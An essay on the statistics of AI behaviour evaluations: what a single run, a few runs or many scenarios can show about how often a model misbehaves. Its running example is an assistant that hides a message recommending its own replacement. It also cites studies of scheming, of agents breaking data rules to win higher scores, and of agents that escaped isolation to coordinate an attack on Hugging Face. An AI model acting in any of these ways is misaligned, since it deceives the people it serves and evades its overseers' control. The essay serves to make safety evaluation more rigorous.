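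A model's replies can be repetitive even when a request has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 replies per model to each of 100 open-ended requests at temperature 1. They scored how similar the replies were in meaning, and in 79% of cases the average score was above 0.8. Replies paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers were variations on time as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver. But similar texts can contain opposite decisions. Two long summaries of an executive's inbox might differ only in whether they include the colleague's recommendation.

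There is also some evidence that recent models are steady when the wording changes. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) describes a test of three leading models on clinical decisions. The models departed from their usual decision about 3% of the time when the researchers repeated a case word for word, and below 9% of the time when they reworded the phrases that expressed the values at stake. The two rates were not statistically distinguishable. The rate rose sharply only when the researchers reversed the ethical point of the case. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) likewise reports no reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 reworded questions about whether to deal first with a living being or an object. That is weaker evidence for the argument, because an average can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions.

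In Larsen's tests, a single reply was more likely to be typical on some topics than on others. For each request, Larsen calculated the share of the 20 replies that had the most common label, which is also the chance that one reply picked at random from the 20 is typical. In an exploratory breakdown by topic, this share averaged 0.99 for requests about self-harm and 0.57 for requests involving copyright.

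Larsen also found that the more often a model complied with a request, the less stable its replies to that request tended to be. A single compliance is therefore more likely than a single refusal to come from a request that the model answers inconsistently. If this holds more widely, a single compliance, which evaluators are more likely to notice and report, is a worse guide to the model's usual behaviour than a single refusal.

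Small changes to the input can matter too. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models that moderate content, tests the effect of swapping the letters labelling the two possible answers, "flag" and "do not flag". On one set of ethical judgements, Google's Gemma 2 9B had wrongly flagged 26% of the acceptable items and missed 6% of the bad ones. After the swap, it wrongly flagged 4% and missed 46%. Rewording the instruction hardly changed its errors. But *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) cites earlier work in which some paraphrases of political statements switched a model's answer from one side to the other.

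*Framing Matters* (2026) distinguishes wording from how a story is framed. Across six model families, value-laden narration changed decisions 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, while vivid narration changed them no more often than paraphrasing.

Changes to the system prompt can have much larger effects. *History Anchors* (2026) compares models' choices in 100 scenarios under a neutral system prompt and a "consistency" prompt. The consistency prompt raised the rate of unsafe choices by 96 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 91 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but by only 14 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code, with opportunities to scheme. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they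 sometimes did when a prompt encouraged them to act as agents with goals or gave them a hidden goal.

These results give an evaluator some idea of how far a single trial generalizes. For a recent model with a fixed system prompt, the exact wording of a message may make little or no difference, so one trial may be enough to show how the model responds to other wordings of the same message. But a result under one system prompt may not hold under another.

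Message-hiding is clearly not uniform across a wider range of cases. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro suppressed the unwelcome message in about a quarter of its runs, across a mix of scenarios. Someone who saw one such run and expected the same in the others would have been wrong in about three-quarters of them.

The model might still be uniform in the narrower sense, making the same decision each time one scenario is repeated. The obvious way to find out is to repeat the scenario, but then the evaluator is no longer relying on a single run. Chemists avoid this problem because they have already measured many other substances. Mill held that our belief in the uniformity of nature is itself a generalisation from experience, and that an induction needs uniformity only in the class of phenomena it concerns. An evaluator could justify relying on a single run in the same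 way, by first running many message-sorting scenarios many times each. If the model nearly always made the same decision when a scenario was repeated, one run of a new scenario would be good evidence of what the model usually does in it. This justification would apply only to that model and that type of decision.

### What one run settles by itself

A single run in which the assistant hides the message shows that it can do so, and the evaluator needs no licence to generalise. The same run refutes the claim that this assistant never hides messages from the executive, just as one black swan refuted the belief that all swans are white. Objections to anecdotal evidence have little force here. The evaluator only has to defend the claim that the experiment was "properly made", as Mill put it about the chemist.

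If the assistant had passed the message on, that run would have refuted the claim that it always hides such messages, but hardly anyone makes that claim. The run would not have ruled out the possibility that the assistant sometimes hides them. We should expect a single run to be harmless whether the assistant hides the message in 1% of runs or never. Even an assistant that hides it in 40% of runs would pass a one-run test 60% of the time.

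Mill held that a lack of counterexamples counts as evidence only if we have reason to believe that we would have known of any that existed. One run has only a 1% chance of revealing a harmful behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs. We can therefore conclude from one harmless run that the model lacks the behaviour only if we already have grounds for thinking that its runs are alike.

### Rare behaviour at scale

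Knowing that a behaviour is possible is worth more when a model runs very often. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant hides a message recommending its replacement once in 100,000 runs, and that across all its customers it receives a million such messages. If p is the rate, n is the number of runs and the runs are independent, the probability that it hides at least one is

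1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.99995.

On average it would hide ten messages, so customers would almost certainly lose at least one. A test of 1,000 runs would have only about a 1% chance of catching it.

The value of p varies across real inputs. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have a small but non-zero chance of producing the bad behaviour, and that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest chance. They therefore estimated this probability for each query in a small test set and extrapolated from the ten highest values. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that the test queries resemble those the model will receive.

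How much a rare failure matters depends on the harm it could do. Ten hidden notes among a million might be a nuisance, but Jones and colleagues consider cases such as a model giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals, where a single failure could be catastrophic.

It also depends on p, which a possibility claim doesn't specify. If the assistant hid such messages once in a trillion runs, the chance that it would hide any of the million would be about one in a million. A rate that low is hard to believe if the assistant hid the message the first time anyone tried the scenario, but easier to believe if the evaluator searched billions of runs to find one example. A transcript offered as proof of possibility should therefore come with the number of runs it took to find it.

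## What one run or a few runs say about a rate

To estimate how often the assistant hides the message, the evaluator can treat reruns of the office scenario as tosses of a bent coin. Each has the same unknown probability p, the local rate, of ending with the message hidden, and no run influences another. The probability of k hidings in n runs is

[n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

### After one run

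Suppose the assistant hides the message in its only run. The observed rate is 100%, but many other rates could have produced the same result. A 95% confidence interval excludes every value of p that would make a result at least this high, or at least this low, less than 2.5% likely. With one run, the chance that the assistant hides the message is p itself, so the interval excludes values below 0.025. No value is too high, because a model that always hides the message would have hidden it this time. The interval therefore runs from 0.025 to 1.

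A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a distribution expressing how plausible each rate seemed beforehand. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose two numbers act like counts of imaginary earlier runs with and without the behaviour. After r occurrences in n runs, it becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r), with mean (a + r)/(a + b + n). If every rate seemed equally plausible, the prior is Beta(1, 1), and one run with the behaviour changes it to Beta(2, 1), with mean 2/3. The probability that the rate lies below p is then p², so the middle 95% of the distribution extends from √0.025 to √0.975, or about 0.16 to 0.99.

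That is narrower than the confidence interval, but only because the prior added information. A uniform prior puts half its weight on rates above 50%, which is odd for message-hiding. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models suppressed the unwelcome message in about 6% of runs. A prior with roughly that mean, Beta(1, 15), becomes Beta(2, 15) after the same run, and its mean rises only to 12%. Two evaluators could therefore watch the same run, do the arithmetic correctly, and estimate 67% and 12%.

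### After a few runs

If the behaviour never occurs in n runs, its highest credible rate is the rate p at which it would be absent from all n runs 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the behaviour occurs in every run, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs | If the assistant never hides the message, its rate is at most | If it always hides the message, its rate is at least |
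|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 97.0% |

These bounds are one-sided, with the whole 5% allowance for error on one side, so the lower bound from a single run that shows the behavior is 5% rather than 2.5%. If none of n runs shows the behavior, the upper bound is approximately 3/n.

If the assistant hides this message in all five of five runs, that is good evidence that it hides the message more often than not. If it hides the message in none of them, that is much weaker evidence that hiding is rare, since a model that hides the message in 40% of runs would produce the same result about 8% of the time. Mixed results also leave the rate uncertain. If the assistant hides the message in three of ten runs, the 95% interval for its rate of hiding runs from 7% to 65%.

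### Stopping when something happens

Those bounds assume that the evaluator chose the number of runs in advance. But evaluators often run a scenario a few times, see something interesting and stop to write it up.

Suppose the true rate is 30%, and an evaluator wants to show that the assistant hides the message at least half the time. They check after every run and stop as soon as the assistant has hidden the message in at least half the runs so far. With no limit on the number of runs, this succeeds 60% of the time. The assistant hides the message on the first run 30% of the time, and another 30% of the time it doesn't, but the share of runs in which it does later reaches half. If the evaluator had committed to 20 runs in advance, the assistant would have hidden the message in at least half of them only about 5% of the time.

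Stopping at the first hiding also inflates the estimate. If the true rate is 5% and many evaluators each run the scenario until they see one hiding, then report one divided by the number of runs, their reports will average about 16%. Evaluators who see a hiding on the first or second run report 100% or 50%, which pulls up the average.

Bayesian updating works better here than a confidence interval because its result doesn't depend on whether the evaluator planned seven runs or planned to stop at the first hiding. Suppose the assistant passes the message on six times and then hides it. If p is the rate of hiding, that sequence has probability p(1 − p)⁶ under either plan, so the updated distribution is the same. The upper limit of the confidence interval, however, is 58% for seven planned runs and 46% for stopping at the first hiding. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this property of Bayesian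 updating to save money in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. Their algorithm uses the results so far to choose which prompt to run next, and on two benchmarks for agents it needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than cycling through the prompts in order.

But the evaluator still has to report all seven runs. If they publish only the last transcript, readers will treat the evidence as one case of hiding in one run, and no statistical method will let them recover the six runs without hiding.

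### What one run can tell apart

An evaluator can learn little about the exact value of a rate from one run, but one run can help separate hypotheses that make very different predictions. Suppose the evaluator is considering only two hypotheses. On the first, the assistant hides the message in 90% of runs of this scenario. On the second, it does so in 5%, perhaps because it occasionally misfiles things. If the assistant hides the message in one run, that result is 0.9/0.05 = 18 times as probable on the first hypothesis as on the second, so Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by 18. If the evaluator gave the first hypothesis a 1% chance beforehand, its odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of about 15%. If the assistant also hid the message in a second run, the probability would rise to 77%, and a third such run would raise it to 98%.

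If a model's rate of a behaviour is either 5% or zero, one run without the behaviour is almost no evidence about which is right. That result has a 95% probability if the rate is 5% and is certain if the rate is zero, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the 5% rate a probability of 48.7%. It would take 59 runs, all without the behaviour, to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of zero.

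The likelihood ratio of 18 holds if the evaluator ran the scenario once and would have reported the result either way. If the evaluator was instead willing to run it up to 20 times and report the first bad run, a model with a 5% rate would have produced one 64% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.6, and the probability of the 90% hypothesis rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

Considering only two rates also overstates the support for the more alarming one. Suppose the evaluator instead starts with a 1% chance that the rate is 90%, a 20% chance that it is 30% and a 79% chance that it is 5%. After one run in which the model hides something, these chances become 8%, 55% and 36%. The run still shifts the evaluator's beliefs considerably, but mostly towards the 30% rate, which the two-rate comparison left out.

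### Pausing without being convinced

A 15% probability is too low to conclude that an assistant habitually hides messages, but it may be high enough to justify taking the assistant off the executive's inbox for a week. Suppose a pause does one unit of harm, and leaving a message-hiding assistant in place does 50. The expected harm of leaving the assistant in place is then 50 times the probability that it has the disposition, so a pause is better whenever that probability exceeds 2%. Before the run, the probability was 1% and the expected harm was 0.5, so a pause was not justified. At 15%, the expected harm is about 7.5, so the evaluator can recommend a pause while still saying that the assistant probably does not have the disposition.

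Such a low bar for pausing makes false alarms frequent. If 10 of 1,000 assistants hide the message 90% of the time and the other 990 do so 5% of the time, then in one run each, about 9 of the 10 will hide it, and so will about 50 of the 990. Around 85% of the pauses will be unnecessary. With the losses assumed above, the policy still loses about 59 units to pauses and 50 to the one bad assistant it misses, compared with 500 for never pausing. But those losses may change, because engineers who have been through fifty unnecessary pauses may well ignore the next one.

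The objection gets stronger as testing expands. If an assistant has a 5% chance of hiding in each scenario, it is more than 99% likely to hide at least once across 100 scenarios. A rule that pauses deployment after any hiding would then stop nearly every assistant, so it would no longer distinguish good ones from bad ones.

A low bar for pausing is tolerable because the pause can be short, lasting only until more runs are finished. Ten more runs of the scenario would separate a 90% rate from a 5% rate almost perfectly. An assistant with the higher rate would have a more than 99.9% chance of hiding the message in at least five of the ten, and one with the lower rate would have a less than 0.01% chance. For a dangerous action in a live system, where repeating the test is slow or risky, the evaluator may have to accept more false alarms.

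*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score for risk estimates with an adjustable penalty for guessing too low, because underestimates can miss real failures and overestimates create false alarms. In tests on very small language models, a method that tended to overestimate did well when low guesses carried a heavy penalty, and a less biased one usually did best when the penalties were about equal. The score is "proper", which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. The assistant's evaluator likewise has good reason to act cautiously on an estimate of 15%, but no reason to report it as 60%.

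### How much real runs vary

How much this matters depends on how often real models have middling rates. Bjarnason and colleagues, whose coding agents diverged within the first few tokens, measured the effect on outcomes. They tested three models in two agent programs at two temperatures, running each combination ten times on 500 coding tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. The best and worst of each combination's ten overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores still varied at temperature 0.

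The scores differ by only a few points because each one averages 500 tasks, which cancels out most of the luck. Results on individual tasks are a better guide to how informative one run of one scenario is. An agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. The other 37% of tasks would have both successes and failures, so an observer who saw only one attempt could have drawn either conclusion. With the stronger model Devstral-2, the figure was 27%.

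Kher and colleagues compared a single run of each prompt with repeated runs. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano a web-search tool and 27 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. In one run per question at temperature 0, the agent answered 17 correctly, or 63%. After repeated runs at temperature 1, the estimate of its average success rate was centred on 54%. The gap amounts to two or three questions, and some of it may come from the change in temperature. The number of questions the agent would answer correctly more than 90% of the time was most likely only 6.

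Single failures were also misleading. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, another agent failed 4 of 15 tasks in its single run but solved two of those four in at least 10 of 15 repeated attempts. A single success cannot distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 99%, because it is only 1.65 times as likely at the higher rate.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave six pairings of coding agent and model the same task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each pairing 52 times. A typical pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across identical runs, more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores. When they compared pairings using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

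In 10 of the 312 runs in the same experiment, the agent broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training on a file meant only for evaluation. Those 10 runs included the seven with the highest scores, so someone who read only the top-scoring transcripts would have found rule-breaking in every one, although it occurred in about 3% of runs. Reading three transcripts at random would have given about a 9% chance of seeing it at all.

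### Rates too low to count

Counting is impractical for very rare behaviour. An evaluator would need about 300,000 runs without the behaviour to bring the upper bound on its rate down to one in 100,000. Researchers have therefore looked for information in runs where the behaviour does not occur.

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries in a small test set. They rely on a model assigning a probability to every possible output. A query may produce a harmless reply even when the model gives a harmful one a probability of, for example, 0.0001. An evaluator with access to the token probabilities can calculate this figure without the model ever producing the harmful reply. Jones and colleagues call it the query's elicitation probability and estimate how high it is for the worst query in 100, in 1,000 and so on.

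The method converts each probability p to the score −log(−log p). Near the top of the range, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, and the method extends that line to larger numbers of queries. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³, so the exponent shrinks to three-quarters. If the pattern continues, the worst in 10,000 will have 10^−2.25, or about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%.

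Jones and colleagues also tried this on behaviour close to that of the message-hiding assistant. They wrote 100,000 system prompts giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. In the harder cases, where no system prompt in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than not, they were off by 0.14. This is encouraging, though answering a multiple-choice question is very different from hiding a message during ordinary work.

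An extrapolated line can be badly wrong when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They propose training the model until its worst cases follow the line, which a developer can do but an outside evaluator can't.

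Another approach is to make the rare behaviour common and then correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it complies with harmful requests more readily, then sample replies from this unsafe version. They weight each harmful reply by how much less probable it is under the original model, so a reply that the original is 1,000 times less likely to write counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of including even one harmful reply. Each weight is a product of one probability ratio per token, so the estimates would probably be much noisier for an agent whose run lasts thousands of tokens.

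Angell and colleagues also sampled many replies to each request, which shows how much a single output can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. When the model always took its top-scoring token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. With that many replies, even rare errors by the AI judge that labels them matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests, even if every reply were harmless. The judge they used flagged only 18% of requests for another model, Olmo 3 7B, so its errors are unlikely to explain most of the Llama result.

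Both of these methods use information that companies often keep private, such as token probabilities or the model's internal activity. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the replies. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, one in ten of those produces a very long reply, and one in ten of those produces an enormous one, then an enormous reply has a probability of one in 1,000, and the evaluator only has to estimate rates of one in ten. The method worked with as few as 200 queries, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, and hiding a message is closer to all or nothing. The prompts were also strings of tokens generated from random numbers, so, as Eshra and colleagues acknowledge, the results do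 not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

OpenAI tests new models in conditions closer to real use by replaying past conversations with them before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes the procedure, which keeps the earlier part of a conversation fixed, samples the new model's next response and checks it for misbehaviour. The resulting rates are forecasts that the company can compare with what happens after release. In OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method still relies on counting, and Eshra and colleagues point out that it loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

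### Runs that are not independent

All the intervals above assume that each run is a fresh draw. If the runs influence one another or share some hidden cause, they tend to go the same way, and a large number of them may contain little information. Suppose that every pair of runs has the same correlation r. The variance of the observed rate is then 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for independent runs, so n runs are worth only

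n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0, this is n. With r = 1, it is one, however many runs there are.

Runs can be correlated even if they have no contact with each other. Repeats of one scenario are independent draws for estimating that scenario's local rate, but not for estimating the general rate, because they share whatever is peculiar to the scenario. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each, under each of two prompts. On average, a model solved a problem all five times or failed it all five times in 80% of cases. The typical correlation between attempts at the same problem was 0.74, so five attempts at one problem gave about as much information about performance on new problems as 1.3 attempts at different ones.

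Runs can also affect each other directly, through messages, a shared database or a memory that persists between sessions. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

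The agents in these 1,200 runs were reading one another's messages and handing out tasks, so the runs were not independent. Of 30 transcripts that METR picked at random, 9 contained assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. If the runs had been independent, the estimate that 58% of such agents join would have a margin of error of 3 percentage points either way. If the correlation between agents was 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 1,200 runs count as 1,200/120.9, or about 10, independent runs, and the margin of error is about 30 points. The estimate also covers only agents that had found the board, and they came from several different models.

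Adding more agents to the same board would hardly help, because with a correlation of 0.1 the effective number can never exceed 10. Splitting the original 1,200 agents into ten groups of 120, isolated from one another, would raise the effective number to about 93 if the correlation within each group stayed the same.

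## How representative the trials must be

Splitting agents into isolated groups helps because each group is a new sample of whatever its members have in common. New scenarios help an evaluator estimate a general rate for the same reason. The more the assistant's rate within each scenario differs from one scenario to another, the more new scenarios help compared with repeated runs.

### Two sources of error

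Milletarì and Kundu derive a formula for this. Suppose an evaluator draws m scenarios at random from some population and runs each one n times. Each scenario has its own local rate, ρ, and these rates vary around the general rate with variance τ². The observed rate in a scenario also differs from ρ through luck, with variance ρ(1 − ρ)/n. If w is the average of ρ(1 − ρ) over the population, the two variances add up to τ² + w/n. Averaging over m independently drawn scenarios divides that by m:

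variance of the estimated general rate = (τ² + w/n) / m.

More runs of each scenario shrink only the w/n term. More scenarios shrink both.

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with a population of two tasks, on which an agent has rates of 0.2 and 0.8. The first comes up with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25, so the general rate is 0.35. We can treat these as two kinds of office, in which the message-sorting assistant hides the recommendation 20% and 80% of the time. Then

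τ² = 0.75 × (0.2 − 0.35)² + 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.35)² = 0.0675,

and w is 0.16, because 0.2 × 0.8 is the same for both. One scenario run 100 times gives a variance of 0.0675 + 0.0016, which is a standard error of about 0.26. Ten scenarios run once each give (0.0675 + 0.16)/10, a standard error of about 0.15, for a tenth of the runs. An evaluator who can afford 100 runs has these options:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error of the general rate |
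|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |

An evaluator who chose the first row would draw an office of the first kind three times in four, and their 100 runs would then give a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 28%. That interval is good for the local rate but excludes the true general rate of 35%. The evaluator would see no sign of this problem, and they couldn't correct the interval because estimating τ² requires at least two scenarios.

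Pooling all the runs causes the same mistake when there are many scenarios. In a simulation, Milletarì and Kundu assigned each of 20 tasks a random success rate and made 20 attempts at each task. The average success rate was 48%. Its standard error was 7.3 percentage points when they grouped the attempts by task, and 2.5 points when they treated the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks.

Some repetition can still make sense, because writing a believable scenario takes longer than rerunning one. If writing a scenario takes c times as long as a run, about √(c × w/τ²) runs of each scenario give the most precise estimate for the time available. With the numbers above and c = 20, that is about seven runs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses a more general version of this reasoning, generalisability theory, which language testers have long used to separate the variance due to raters,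 tasks and occasions. The paper separates the variance due to the prompt, the model and the run in ratings that language models give, and calculates how many of each a researcher needs.

### Sampling situations as well as subjects

The psychologist Egon Brunswik raised the same problem about human experiments in the 1940s. According to *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998), he complained of a "double standard" in which psychologists sampled people carefully but generalised freely to situations they had not sampled. In a typical study of how well people judge character, up to several hundred participants would rate the traits of a single person, and the researchers would then report how accurately people judge others in general. Someone who runs one office scenario a thousand times and then reports how an assistant generally treats messages about its replacement makes the same mistake.

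Brunswik's remedy, representative design, was to draw situations at random from the environment to which the results were meant to apply. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe a 1944 study in which an experimenter accompanied one student on her daily routine over four weeks. At 180 random moments, the experimenter asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at. A study of one person is a weak basis for claims about people in general, but the design suits an AI model rather well because a model's copies do not differ as people do.

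The choice of test situations can create an effect that looks like a trait of the subject. Psychologists had found that people are overconfident when they answer questions such as which of two cities is larger. In a 1991 experiment that Dhami and colleagues review, participants who answered questions the experimenters had selected were 67% confident on average and got 53% right. When the questions were about randomly drawn pairs of German cities, participants were 71% confident on average and got 72% right. The proposed explanation was that experimenters tend to select questions on which a normally reliable clue, such as whether a city has a busy airport, points to the wrong answer. A later review of 130 data sets found the same pattern, with overconfidence close to zero when the questions were representative.

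People who write scenarios for AI models are prone to the same bias. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that they deliberately modified their environments until some bad behaviour appeared. A scenario writer who does this without noticing could report a general tendency in the model when the result mostly reflects which scenarios the writer thought were worth keeping.

Representative situations do not always change the result. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies comparing people's judgements of realistic and artificial cases, with mixed results. In one, seven livestock experts appeared to use 9 to 11 features when judging hypothetical pigs described on paper, but fewer than three when judging photographs of real pigs. Even that contrast is hard to interpret, because there were 64 descriptions but only eight photographs, and a statistical test on so few cases will miss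 many features that matter. Other studies, of doctors and of arbitrators in pay disputes, found no clear difference.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark showed how this problem arises in statistical tests and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) explains that researchers commit it when they treat the words or sentences in an experiment as fixed, although these are only a sample of the language they want to draw conclusions about.

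Suppose an evaluator writes ten messages that recommend replacing the assistant and ten about other subjects, and runs each one 100 times. Suppose also that the subject makes no difference and each message has a hiding rate of either 20% or 80%, with the same probabilities as before. By chance, one set will usually contain more 80% messages than the other. A test that treats the 2,000 runs as independent will show a significant difference about three times in four, when it should do so one time in twenty. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated tests of this kind and found that, in extreme cases, false positives were at least ten times as common as intended.

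The usual remedy today is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of interest while allowing for random variation between items. Some fields were slow to adopt it. Westfall, Nichols and colleagues (2017) reported in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* that analyses in brain-imaging research universally failed to allow for variation between stimuli in this way, so the conclusions strictly applied only to the exact faces or words that participants had seen.

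Experimental design can also deal with part of the problem. Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with `the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, discuss matching or counterbalancing items to control the variation between them. An evaluator could use the same ten offices in both conditions and change only the one message, so that neither condition gets the easier offices.

Evaluators of language models can also err in the other direction, by running each prompt only once. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers who do this treat the single output as typical of the prompt. If two prompts then give different results, the researchers may attribute to the wording a difference that came from sampling. So an evaluator who spreads 100 runs over 100 scenarios gets the best estimate of the general rate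 but can't tell which scenarios are dangerous.

### Whether sampling is the right remedy

Tal Yarkoni, who co-wrote the brain-imaging paper, extended Clark's argument to everything researchers want to generalise over, including tasks and research sites. *The generalizability crisis* argues that ignoring this variation can greatly increase the rate of false positives, and that many of psychology's sweeping verbal conclusions have no meaningful connection to the statistics behind them. The journal published 38 commentaries on it.

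Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, deny that psychology has such a crisis. They argue that psychologists study hypothetical concepts, and that nobody can sample from all the possible ways to measure such a concept because nobody can define that set. They think researchers already have two established ways to evaluate generality, looking for cases that would refute a general claim and looking for cases that confirm it.

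I think their objection is strong against trying to sample all possible tests of "deceptiveness", but weaker against sampling messages that recommend replacing an assistant, since such messages exist and a company could collect them. Searching for refutations works best on universal claims, and no single run can refute a statistical claim like "this assistant hides about 6% of such messages".

Donkin and colleagues (2021), in *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories*, object instead that generality comes from theories that explain what different cases have in common. Chemists can generalise about bismuth without having drawn a random sample of the world's supply. Similarly, an evaluator who knew that the assistant dismisses any message containing a complaint about software could predict its behaviour in offices that nobody had tested. But nobody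 has a mature theory of this kind for language models, so evaluators mostly have to sample for now.

### Averaging over many occasions

Personality psychologists had a related dispute. In 1968, Walter Mischel pointed out that people's behaviour in one situation predicts their behaviour in another rather poorly, with correlations rarely above 0.3. Seymour Epstein replied that single occasions are unreliable measures. He had people record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks, and found that single days predicted each other poorly but averages over many days agreed well with each other.

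The Spearman-Brown formula predicts this. If single occasions correlate at r, averages over k occasions correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.2 and k = 14, the result is 2.8/3.6, or about 0.78. The formula follows from the same reasoning as the two-level variance, because averaging reduces chance variation between occasions and leaves the lasting differences between people. It describes how consistently people differ from one another, not how often any of them does something. If every model hid twice as many messages in one set of offices as in another, the two sets of rates could still correlate perfectly across models.

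Situationists such as Mischel answered that averaging over many similar days shows that behaviour is stable over time, not that it is consistent across situations. Suppose that, across a group of AI models, 20% of the variance in single runs comes from a model's general tendency to hide messages, 30% from how it reacts to the particular scenario, and 50% from chance. Single runs in two different scenarios then correlate at 0.2. If the evaluator averages 14 runs of one scenario and compares them with the average of 14 runs of another, the correlation rises to only 0.37, and more runs cannot raise it above 0.4. If each average instead covers one run in each of 14 different scenarios, the correlation is 0.78.

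Even 14 different scenarios support a conclusion only about the range they came from. If all of them are set in offices, the average may be a poor guide to how the assistant behaves in a hospital. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* quotes Epstein's view that even a replicable result would probably not be general enough "across minor variations in stimulus conditions" to be scientifically useful.

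### What each claim requires

A claim that a model can behave in some way doesn't require a representative scenario. Even a very contrived office scenario is enough, including one the evaluator found by searching for bad behaviour.

A claim about a local rate concerns only one scenario, so the runs must match that scenario in everything the claim covers, such as the model version, the temperature and the tools.

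A claim about a general rate requires a defined population of scenarios and a sample with a known relation to that population, most simply a random sample. Milletarì and Kundu's formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population, and they warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Ten scenarios that one person wrote in an afternoon may be so similar in style that they provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent scenarios.

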